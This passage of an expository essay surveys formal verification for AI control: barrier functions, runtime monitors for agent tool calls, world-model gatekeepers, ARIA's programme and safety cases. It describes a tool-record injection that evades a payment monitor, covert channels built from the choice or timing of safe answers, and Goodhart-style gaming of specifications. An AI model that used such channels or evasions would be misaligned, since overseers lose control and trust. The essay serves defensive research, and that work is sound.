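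On ice, the same car might manage only 2 m/s² and would need 100 m to stop. If it starts braking at 40 m, it hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). The proof is still correct, but its premise about the brakes is false, and a braking test on that road would have shown this. The car could also test the premise as it drives, by braking lightly and comparing its actual deceleration with the expected value. If it detected the ice in time to slow to 12 m/s, 40 m would again be enough to stop.

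Ames and colleagues note that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside the envelope, enforcing the same inequality brings it back in. This is useful if the boundary is a lane marking, but less useful if it is a wall, because the system will already have hit it.

### Backup controllers

Barrier functions can be hard to find. Ames and colleagues describe one method, which starts from a backup manoeuvre such as hard braking or swerving. For each state, one calculates what would happen if the backup took over there, and sets h to the smallest safety margin along the way. For the car, this again gives d − v²/10, the distance left after an emergency stop.

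In a simpler design, the monitor checks before each step whether the backup could still keep the system safe if the untrusted controller had control for one more step. If not, the backup takes over at once. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and makes ten decisions a second, so it covers 2 m between decisions. With 43 m left, it may continue, because it could still stop from 41 m. With 41 m left, it must brake, because at the next decision it would have only 39 m, and it needs 40 m to stop.

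"The backup would work from here" is an invariant, like the limit on messages in Lamport's buffer. Engineers therefore have to verify only the backup and the switching rule, and the main controller can be a network of any size. The drawback is that a backup that brakes gently has to take over early, at 80 m if it brakes at only 2.5 m/s².

### Certificates that a network proposes

For systems with many interacting variables, a person may not find a barrier function. The same is true of Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles into a target state by assigning each state a number that falls as the system moves and is lowest at the target. Ammann expects AI to take over the search, because checking either kind of function can take far less work than finding one. As with machine-checked proofs, the result then doesn't depend on the reliability of the system that found it.

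Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check barrier functions that are neural networks. The inequality involves the network's slope as well as its value, so they extended CROWN's straight-line bounds to cover slopes too. Their program divides the set of states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits a piece in two wherever the bounds are too loose to decide whether the inequality holds.

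The new method verified the networks for all six test systems on a single modest graphics card. The largest network had three hidden layers with 128, 256 and 128 units, about 66,000 parameters, and took 145 seconds. A general-purpose solver, dReal, ran out of time on that network. On another, dReal took 635 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the new method. One of the smaller networks took the new method 36 minutes because the program had to examine 3 million pieces, so size was not the main difficulty.

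A language model can also propose the certificate as an ordinary formula. In one example from Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the barrier function

h = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which makes the envelope a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Four statements then need proof: the controller's commands stay within their limits, the envelope contains every starting point, it contains no forbidden point, and h rises everywhere on the boundary. Automatic solvers proved the first three. The last one contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver hit its 30-second limit. The language model then wrote a proof in Lean, which the checker accepted on the third attempt.

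Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems this way. At least one of five earlier tools could handle 51 of these systems, and the new method succeeded on 40 of the 51. The earlier tools together succeeded on 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those results met the exact conditions when checked. Some tools had accepted small numerical tolerances or left out a region around the target state. Most of the 105 systems are small, though, and only 25 have five or more state variables.

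Researchers have also trained networks to produce certificates for other kinds of claim. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses such certificates to bound the probability that a randomly disturbed system reaches its goal without entering a dangerous region. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains a network to supply the shrinking quantity needed to prove "eventually" (liveness) requirements on chip designs. A solver then confirms that the quantity behaves as required in every possible run.

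None of these checkers tests whether the equations it receives are accurate. If the equations give the car's braking as 5 m/s², the checkers would approve the 40 m rule even in January, when the road may be too icy for the car to brake that hard.

### Rules for an agent's tool calls

The hospital's agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "order 400 boxes of drug 17". A monitor can check these calls exactly, even though it can't interpret the text around them.

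*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses the rules as logical formulas about the sequence of calls. For example, an airline's booking agent must check that the passenger hasn't already flown on a reservation before cancelling it. Another rule requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make it up. A language model drafts the formulas from the written policy, and people correct them. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks, and each set needed between 24 and 41 formulas.

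The agent first writes a plan, and a verifier checks that the plan obeys the rules and can't get stuck. Then a monitor checks every call before it happens. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for another route in the plan.

He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks with four models. The table shows results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

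| | Airline bookings | Shop orders | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 114 | 43 |
| Completed without Soteria | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Completed without Soteria and without breaking a rule | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed with Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Cost per task, without and with | $0.32, $0.80 | $0.37, $0.64 | $0.97, $0.43 |

With Soteria, none of the four models broke a rule, but the monitor enforced the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. While auditing the results, they found rules they had encoded wrongly or left out. The result therefore shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas match the airline's policy.

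With Soteria, the agent completed more booking and shopping tasks, probably because it had a checked plan to return to when blocked. It completed fewer file and document tasks, but most of those it had completed without Soteria involved breaking a rule. Even with verified plans, two weaker models tested on the airline tasks without the monitor still committed 12 and 22 violations.

He and colleagues include a rule that the agent must eventually read back a file after writing it, which looks unenforceable by Schneider's result. They can enforce it because a task has an end. The verifier requires every successful path through the plan to include the reading step, and the monitor checks for outstanding duties when the agent finishes. The agent must therefore read the file back before the task counts as complete, which is a safety property.

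### Harm from permitted steps

The monitor also needs reliable facts. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into similar checks, takes its facts only from real tool results and what the user wrote, never from the model's own claims. If the agent says that a pharmacist has approved an order, that doesn't count as an approval.

Tool results can also cause a monitor to miss violations. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined a rule allowing payments only to payees who appeared earlier in the record. An attacker who could add a single line to that record evaded the rule in 94% to 99% of the cases it would otherwise have caught. Requiring the payee to come from the specific lookup that should supply it stopped this attack without adding false alarms.

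Kekatos and colleagues focused mainly on attacks whose individual steps look ordinary. They replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor with five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 recorded attack chains of this kind. In a second collection, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In that collection's banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of the attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

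Those false alarms occurred mostly because the recordings rarely include approvals, so the rule about payments flagged nearly every payment. A hospital that logs each approval with the order it belongs to should have fewer false alarms. Nobody re-ran the agents, so the figures don't show how many tasks the blocking would have caused to fail.

The hospital's monitor therefore needs a memory. To enforce a weekly cap, it has to add up the week's orders for each drug, including any that staff placed by telephone. To protect records, it can allow messages to suppliers to contain only a drug code, a quantity and a delivery address. The supplier might still infer a lot about the patient from an order for a rare drug placed the morning after a celebrity's admission.

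Such monitors cannot enforce the rule "never misleads a doctor", because the tool call "show this text to Dr Weber" is the same whether the text is accurate or misleading. Kekatos and colleagues say that these monitors cannot check rules about the meaning of free text. The monitors also cannot detect whether a permitted order is for the wrong drug for the patient. That would require a gatekeeper with a model of the order's wider consequences.

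### When blocking does harm

If the hospital's rules stopped 29.3% of its 200 daily orders, a pharmacist would have to review about 59 a day. At three minutes each, that would take nearly three hours. A pharmacist who finds almost all of them harmless may start to approve them unread. Holding an order also makes the ward wait, so it is not a safe default in the way that braking usually is for a car.

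The hospital therefore needs its own backup controller, which could be a short program that reorders a fixed quantity when stock runs low. If a delivery takes two days and a ward uses at most 30 boxes of a drug a day, the backup must order while at least 60 boxes remain. An epidemic that doubles the ward's use would raise the stock needed at reordering to 120 boxes, much as ice lengthens a vehicle's stopping distance. Comparing each day's use with the assumed 30 boxes would reveal the problem, perhaps in time for an emergency delivery.

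Two sensible limits can also conflict. If the hospital caps the quantity on order at 100 boxes, at most 100 can arrive every two days, or 50 a day. A ward that uses 60 a day will run out, whatever the agent or the backup does. Alshiekh and colleagues' method would reveal this conflict before the agent placed any orders, if the abstraction allowed for the use of 60 boxes a day. The program would mark every state as lost, so no shield would exist.

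## Proofs relative to a model of the world

A monitor can check that an order stays within its cap, but not that the ward will have enough medicine next week. The ward's supply depends on patients, suppliers and roads, so a proof that it will be sufficient needs premises about all of them. The most ambitious proposal for guaranteeing AI behaviour is to write such premises as a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A powerful AI would then be allowed to act only if there were a proof that the consequences are acceptable in that model.

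### Machines that run only proved code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) presents the boldest version of the proposal. It starts from the observation that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. The program that checks the proofs can also be very small; the paper mentions one with 300 lines of Python.

They want to build this check into hardware, so that a chip would run a program only if the program came with a proof that it met the chip's specification. Chip factories, drones and DNA synthesis machines would have similar checks, and a device would erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, each step would need its own safety proof, so the plan could fail at the design software,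 the chips, the synthesis machine or the drones.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to do the learning, and AI to then turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. They don't expect the most powerful systems in use to be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy for proofs. They argue that little performance would be lost, because the great advantage of networks is in learning rather than running.

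Their forecast that AI would soon transform the search for proofs has come true, but the other half of the plan has not been carried out. The most capable AI systems are still neural networks, and nobody has translated a large one into code that a verifier can handle.

The paper also argues that this is the only way to control an AI as capable as people. The argument relies on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate the property, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

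Failing to find a proof of safety doesn't show that a system is unsafe. If a fully described computer is safe, a proof of its safety exists, but it may be far too long for anyone to find. Once the system includes the outside world, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms are incomplete. If the axioms describing the hospital leave out telephones, nobody can prove that staff never order above the cap by telephone, even if they never do.

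### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A year later, Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers in a more flexible proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls a system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee that rests on a world model, a specification and a verifier. Unlike most proofs about neural networks, such a guarantee covers the effects of the AI's output on the world, not just the output itself.

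The formal definition starts with a policy π, which gives the probability of each action the AI might take, given everything it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns what might happen next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy in a world model. For the hospital, this could be the probability that a ward runs out of a drug. The verifier computes or estimates the number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, such as

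ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.00001

The world model can return a set of probability distributions instead of one, which lets it represent two kinds of uncertainty. The hospital may know that one delivery in a thousand is late, which is an ordinary probability. It may also know that a ward uses between 15 and 30 boxes a day, but not how likely each figure is. This second kind is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and the proof has to hold for every distribution in the set.

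Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. They rank approaches to building each part by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | A weak version | An intermediate version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, levels 0–5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics |
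| Specification, levels 0–7 | 2: rules in plain language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | 5: a formal specification in parts, which AI writes and people audit | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier, levels 0–10 | 1: improvised tests | 6: an estimate that would become correct if the computation ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

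Level 5, the highest level for world models, has no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. A proof that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is at this level.

A high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model gives a rigorous proof about a simulator that may have errors nobody can see.

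The definition also covers estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computing power. That stretches the word "guaranteed", because such an estimate doesn't bound anything at the time someone has to rely on it. Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that no single estimate of this sort is trustworthy, since the computation may not yet have reached the dangerous cases.

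### One order through a gatekeeper

Suppose the hospital's agent wants to order 200 boxes of a drug from a new, cheaper supplier. The ward has 110 boxes left. Under the specification, the probability of running out before new stock arrives must be at most one in 100,000.

The agent sends its proposed order to the gatekeeper along with a proof. The gatekeeper's world model contains three statements:

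- The ward uses at most 30 boxes a day.
- The supplier delivers within three days, except with a probability of at most one in 1,000.
- If the supplier is late, a neighbouring hospital can send boxes the same day, except with a probability of at most one in 100.

The proof is short. In three days the ward uses at most 90 boxes, so it still has at least 20 when the delivery is due. It can run out only if the delivery is late and the neighbouring hospital can't help, and the probability of that is at most

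1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The checker confirms each step, and the gatekeeper sends the order without examining the agent.

If the agent proposed to wait another day before ordering, the ward might need 120 boxes before the delivery, so this proof would fail and the gatekeeper would block the plan. The plan might have been harmless, since the ward would have had ten boxes left if it used 25 a day. The agent can then propose something else, or the short backup program that reorders a fixed quantity can take over.

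After the order is placed, the gatekeeper keeps checking the world model against what happens. If the ward uses 34 boxes on Tuesday, the world model is wrong, even though the shelves are still well stocked. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend switching to a trustworthy backup when such a mismatch appears.

### What the model leaves out

Now suppose the new supplier's tablets have half the usual strength. Once the ward switches to them, it needs twice as many boxes, up to 60 a day. The next time stock falls to 110 boxes, the agent places the same order with the same proof, but the ward could run out on the second day. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model didn't include tablet strength.

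If the managers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something vital, they have to add this to the bound. In the worst case, every such omission leads to harm, so the total probability of harm is at most

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01001

or about 1%. The proof's own bound hardly affects the total. Tightening it from one in 100,000 to one in a billion would leave the total at about 1%, while halving the chance of an omission would halve it.

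The 1% is only a judgement, and it is hard to improve on. To get the total down to one in 10,000, the managers would need to know that the probability of an omission is below about nine in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, this would take about 33,000 independent past orders for which the model's predictions all held, or five and a half months of orders at 200 a day. Even then, orders from the old supplier would provide no evidence of the strength of the new supplier's tablets.

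The risk also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for a policy that provably meets its specification in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy meets the specification in the real world over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 10,000 per order, this is 98% for a day's 200 orders, 87% for a week's and less than 0.1% for a year's. They therefore suggest letting an AI run for a limited time and requiring a new verification before it continues. This helps only if somebody updates the model of the world before the new verification.

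### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that usable world models are possible for the most important threats. One example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified its landing software, but the proof covered only bugs in the code and did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

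Biology is much harder to model than a Mars landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects someone would require simulating years of a whole body's life. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate data about its initial state. When researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain in 2024, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

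Ammann replies that a safety guarantee doesn't need precise predictions. A model that says a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the temperature. The model's range of possibilities only has to include whatever actually happens. The hospital's figure of 30 boxes, for example, doesn't depend on predicting who will fall ill. If the ward has 20 beds and nobody may receive more than one and a half boxes a day, the ward can't use more than 30 a day.

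But a cautious model can easily become useless. A model that allows for any daily use up to 1,000 boxes is almost certainly correct, but under it 110 boxes might not last three hours, so the gatekeeper could approve nothing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, commented under Ammann's reply that it is "risible" to claim that anyone can build models both cautious enough to be correct and narrow enough to be useful. His objection seems too sweeping, since one can easily build such a model for a ward with 20 beds. It is much more plausible for the effects of a political advertisement, because nobody knows what would limit those effects the way the number of beds limits the use of boxes.

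Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but three simulated springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that one can prove how far it is from reality. Ammann acknowledges that the springs have no certified error bound, which matters little in table tennis because a robot that misjudges a ball only loses a point.

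Using several world models at once protects against choosing the wrong one. Suppose the hospital has three models of demand, for ordinary weeks, flu season and an epidemic. It gives them probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the proved bounds on running out are one in 100,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100. The overall bound is

0.7 × 0.00001 + 0.25 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00053

or about one in 1,900. The epidemic accounts for 94% of this, although it is the least likely case. A hospital that doesn't trust its probabilities can require the specification to hold in all three models. Neither approach helps if all three models assume that the tablets have the usual strength.

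Dalrymple and colleagues treat human behaviour in a similar way. The model lists everything a doctor might do rather than predicting what the doctor will do, and the proof has to cover each possibility. This works for a choice between accepting and rejecting an order, but not for everything a doctor might do after a long conversation with a persuasive AI.

They also argue that an AI capable of endangering humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through billions of parameters, where nobody can audit it.

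### Objections that time has changed

Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but thought it was unlikely to help much with modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived, when it would be too late. Ammann expected ordinary AI assistants to help experts draft models and find gaps in them, much as they already help programmers. The 2026 proofs about existing software show how far AI can speed up verification. There is no comparable evidence yet for modelling the physical world, so this part of the disagreement remains open.

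Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a given machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, and hardware that reveals tampering. Proofs of inference now do part of this for hosted AI models. But Dickson is right that a proof about a physical device, such as a DNA synthesis machine, would also need inspections, because somebody has to check that its pumps and valves match the drawings.

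Dickson's complaint that advocates promise failure rates of 0% in the physical world applies mainly to Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper. They write about what is provably impossible, while Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow bounds on probability and uncertainty about the world model. The difficulty of building the world model applies to both papers.

### Moving the problem

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that someone who proves an AI safe in a world model still has to convince everyone else that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proof only replaces one problem with another, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong.

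Moving a problem can still make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess, which fit on a page, with a program that plays chess well, which may be impossible to understand. A gatekeeper that checks moves against the rules can reject every illegal move, even from the best player in the world. The hospital benefits in the same way, because a pharmacist can read the three statements about deliveries but not the agent's parameters.

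If the hospital replaces the agent, it can also keep its world model, whereas it would have to repeat many of its tests. And outsiders can dispute a written premise before anything goes wrong. They might notice that the supplier and the neighbouring hospital use the same bridge. A flood could then stop both deliveries, so the figure of one in 100 would be far too low.

These advantages shrink as the world model grows. If a world model ran to a million lines, most of them written by AI, people would have to trust it much as they now trust the agent. Hatfield-Dodds's advice to ask what could go wrong is also good advice for anyone writing a world model, because a proof can't reveal that the model is missing a premise, such as one about a bridge.

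Hatfield-Dodds has two further objections, mostly to the 2023 paper. One is that formal methods can't handle the parameters of even a small language model. Ammann largely agrees, but a gatekeeper checks what the AI proposes and never needs a proof about the parameters. The other is that ordinary code won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. That is a serious problem for a plan to replace networks with code. Omohundro, commenting under Ammann's reply, says there is no need to eliminate machine learning, because a gatekeeper can stand between a network and the world.

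### What counts as harm

The hospital's specification was easy to write because running out of a drug is easy to define. Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a general definition of harm. The definition gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and sets a default value for what would be normal in the circumstances. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome valued below the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

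Suppose the agent orders a slower-acting drug, and the patient's recovery has a value of 0.6. With the usual drug it would have been 0.8. The order caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. The definition is precise, but it turns most of the disagreement about what counts as harm into disagreement about the default. The paper presents the definition as a starting point and says that applying it to a complex world model would be challenging.

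Dalrymple's 2024 plan for a research programme gives an example of a requirement that limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. This suits a warehouse robot but not the hospital's agent, which could meet the requirement while letting every patient go without insulin, because the patients would have been no better off if the agent had done nothing. The hospital would need a separate requirement that medicines arrive.

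A specification can use a simpler measure in place of harm, but a capable AI may then satisfy the measure and defeat its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law. An agent that must prevent hospital wards from running out of drugs could stock them with ones that will expire, or persuade doctors to prescribe less. A more capable AI therefore needs a more accurate specification.

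Ammann, one of the proposal's main defenders, replies that most uses don't need a complete definition of harm. Engineers can list the states that a particular system must avoid, and if the system has a reliable backup, they only have to prove that the backup can still recover. AI can help by finding surprising cases that a draft specification would allow. Ammann accepts that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. On that view, the proposal wouldn't guarantee that a chatbot "never misleads a doctor".

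### Messages hidden in safe answers

An AI might also use a safe answer to send a message that the specification doesn't mention, such as instructions for another AI. Suppose 1,024 different delivery schedules all meet the specification. The AI can convey ten bits of information by choosing one of them, because 2^10 = 1,024. With one schedule a day, it could send about 3,650 bits a year, enough for a paragraph of text.

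Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. The hospital could ask for the cheapest safe schedule and settle ties alphabetically. The agent could then either give that schedule or decline, so its response conveys at most one bit. If proving uniqueness is too hard, the gatekeeper could limit the number of bits instead.

One commenter pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry a message. The gatekeeper could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time, but only if somebody had thought of timing when writing the model.

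### The DNA synthesis machine

The sharpest dispute is about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and that design software would produce only molecules provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

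In the comments under Ammann's reply, Omohundro says the intention was always for experts on a biosafety board to approve a list of sequences, not for a machine to work out which sequences are safe. The proof would show only that the machine can't make anything that isn't on the list. Such a specification is about as easy to write as the payroll rule. It is also much more modest than the 2023 paper's wording, because the proof wouldn't show that anything on the list is safe.

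The objection applies beyond that paper. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a limit, which requires a model of what the sequence could do to people. They also suggest the easier task of proving that a machine can't make certain known pathogens.

Ammann defends a version between these two. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to show that no pair could let the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Ammann accepts that the test is beyond present capabilities.

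Even if the test worked, it would cover only part of the threat, because a virus that can't enter human cells might still destroy crops. A lock on one machine also doesn't stop someone with an older, unlocked machine, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards. A provable list of permitted sequences would still prevent an AI from misusing the machines that have it. But researchers order new sequences all the time, and each one would have to wait for the board's approval.

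### How narrow is too narrow?

Ammann recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well and in which small disturbances don't grow unpredictably, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people decide. In suitable areas, it is meant to contain AI systems that are too dangerous to release, for example because they could manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers. It isn't meant for an AI that could discover new laws of physics, since it might act in ways that no existing world model includes.

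In the same comment, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to narrow, well-understood areas when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of general AI when asked why guarantees matter. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would be possible under such restrictions.

Ammann answers in part that many narrow guarantees can add up. If verified software protected power stations, water supplies and laboratories, a hostile AI could do less damage, even if nobody had proved anything about that AI. This is a good reason to build the guarantees, but it means giving up the idea that every powerful AI would act only through a gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several projects were only just starting.

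### ARIA's programme

Many of those projects belong to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director, David Dalrymple, was the 2024 paper's lead author. His plan had three strands. The first was to build a language and software for world models, specifications and certificates. The second, in machine learning, was to adapt leading AI models to help experts write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that meet their specifications. The third was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, where deploying it fully could be worth billions of pounds.

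Dalrymple also hoped to change what governments and companies thought possible. The plan uses a simple game-theory model to estimate when it would be rational for them to agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative safety guarantees. The research would have to take less than 15 years and produce more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. According to the plan, people at the time commonly thought it would take 30 years and produce 3%.

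In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed for its main phase. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon have most of the abilities a special team was supposed to develop. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. The prediction about general-purpose models was right for proofs about software, as these models wrote proofs millions of lines long in the following year.

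In the new plan of May 2026, programme director Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for that strand to the software tools. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA gives several reasons for starting there. The need is urgent because AI is making attackers more capable. The HACMS experiments with the quadcopter and helicopter had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled hackers. Dalrymple adds that developers get feedback much faster in information technology than in other fields. The leading candidate for a demonstration in November 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

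The change also avoids the hardest objections, because the world model for a firewall has to describe computers and the messages an attacker might send, but not patients, viruses or public opinion. ARIA can therefore succeed with the firewall even if Dickson was right about the physical world.

The May 2026 plan reports no results from the projects ARIA has funded, so it doesn't provide the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and part of the money for applications was still unallocated in May. Ammann hopes to move from software to physical systems as the tools improve, and the list of possible applications includes supply chains for vaccines and drugs.

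## Combining proofs and tests in a safety case

The hospital can now prove that one of its wishes holds, enforce another and measure how often a third fails. Its managers still have to decide whether to switch the agent on. A safety case is meant to help them base that decision on the separate guarantees. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of North Sea oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

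*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the usual form. The writers of a safety case split a top claim into sub-claims until each one is small enough to support directly with evidence such as a proof or test results. For each claim, they explain why the evidence or sub-claims below it are enough to support it. Many writers also list defeaters, which are reasons why a step might fail. If the evidence is that 500 made-up orders stayed within the cap, one defeater is that all 500 came from adult wards.

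### A small case for the hospital agent

The top claim might be that version 4.2 of the purchasing agent is acceptably safe to use from 1 March to 31 August for ordering medicines and quoting doses. The managers support it with three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Support | Defeater | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never changes the payroll table | A proof about the database's access rules | Another program copies the agent's output into payroll | Match each payroll change to a request from the personnel office |
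| The agent never orders more than the weekly cap for any drug | A monitor that adds up the week's orders and blocks any excess | An order reaches a supplier without passing through the monitor | Compare suppliers' invoices with the monitor's log |
| At most one in 1,000 quoted doses differs from the formulary | Two pharmacists' check of 6,000 random doses from a trial | The pharmacists overlook wrong doses | Plant known wrong doses in the sample |

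The last two columns make the case falsifiable. Suppose an order for two boxes appears on an invoice but not in the monitor's log. Although the weekly cap has held, the argument for it has failed, so the hospital has to find out how the order got past the monitor.

If the managers check 6,000 doses, 13 or more wrong ones would refute the claim, but only zero or one would support it with 95% confidence, because two already put the upper bound on the error rate slightly above one in 1,000. Anything from two to 12 would leave the question open. An agent that gets one dose in 2,000 wrong, half the error rate the claim allows, would pass only about 20% of the time, so the hospital may want to check more than 6,000 doses.

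The bound also counts only the errors that the pharmacists notice. If they find one wrong dose, the evidence supports the sub-claim only if they catch at least 79% of all wrong doses. If they catch only 38 of 50 planted wrong doses (76%), the evidence no longer supports the sub-claim, even though nobody has found another mistake by the agent.

Somebody has to judge whether the three sub-claims are enough to support the top claim, because this can't be calculated. A reviewer might point out that all three could be true even if an order was for 400 boxes of the wrong drug. The managers could add a fourth sub-claim, that a pharmacist compares the drug on each order with the prescription, but somebody would still have to judge whether the four are enough.

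Deciding that one wrong dose in 1,000 is acceptable also takes judgement. Developers often argue that a system is no worse than what it replaces, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that many of the people and systems used for comparison have never had formal certification. If the hospital has never measured its pharmacists' error rate, it can't tell whether the agent is better or worse.

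A safety case usually gets weaker as it gets longer. If the top claim depends on five steps and managers are 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one step is wrong is 23% if the doubts are independent, and may be as high as 25% if they aren't.

### When the failures of two safeguards multiply

Safeguards that back each other up should have the opposite effect, since harm then requires both to fail. Suppose a program and a pharmacist both check every quoted dose, and each misses one wrong dose in 100. If their failures are independent, they both miss

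1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

of the wrong doses. But a mistake that is hard for one safeguard is often hard for the other, like the smudged prescription that two agents misread in the same way. Suppose 5% of wrong doses are hard cases, which each safeguard misses 20% of the time, and neither misses any of the rest. Each still misses 1% overall. But together they miss

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002

or one in 500, which is 20 times as many as the multiplication suggested. This happens even though neither safeguard influences the other.

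In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the mistakes that are hard for one safeguard are also hard for the other. Eckhardt and Lee derived this in 1985 for two programs written to the same specification. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that the covariance can be negative if the designers choose methods with different weaknesses. For example, if the program misses only doses for the wrong patient group and the pharmacist misses only slipped decimal points, they never miss the same one.

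The hospital can test for this by planting 1,000 wrong doses and sending each past both safeguards. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that any dose gets past both is less than 10%. In the example with hard cases, it is 86%. So even one dose getting past both would be a good reason to stop multiplying the two failure rates. To show directly that the joint failure rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need to plant about 30,000 wrong doses and have none get past both.

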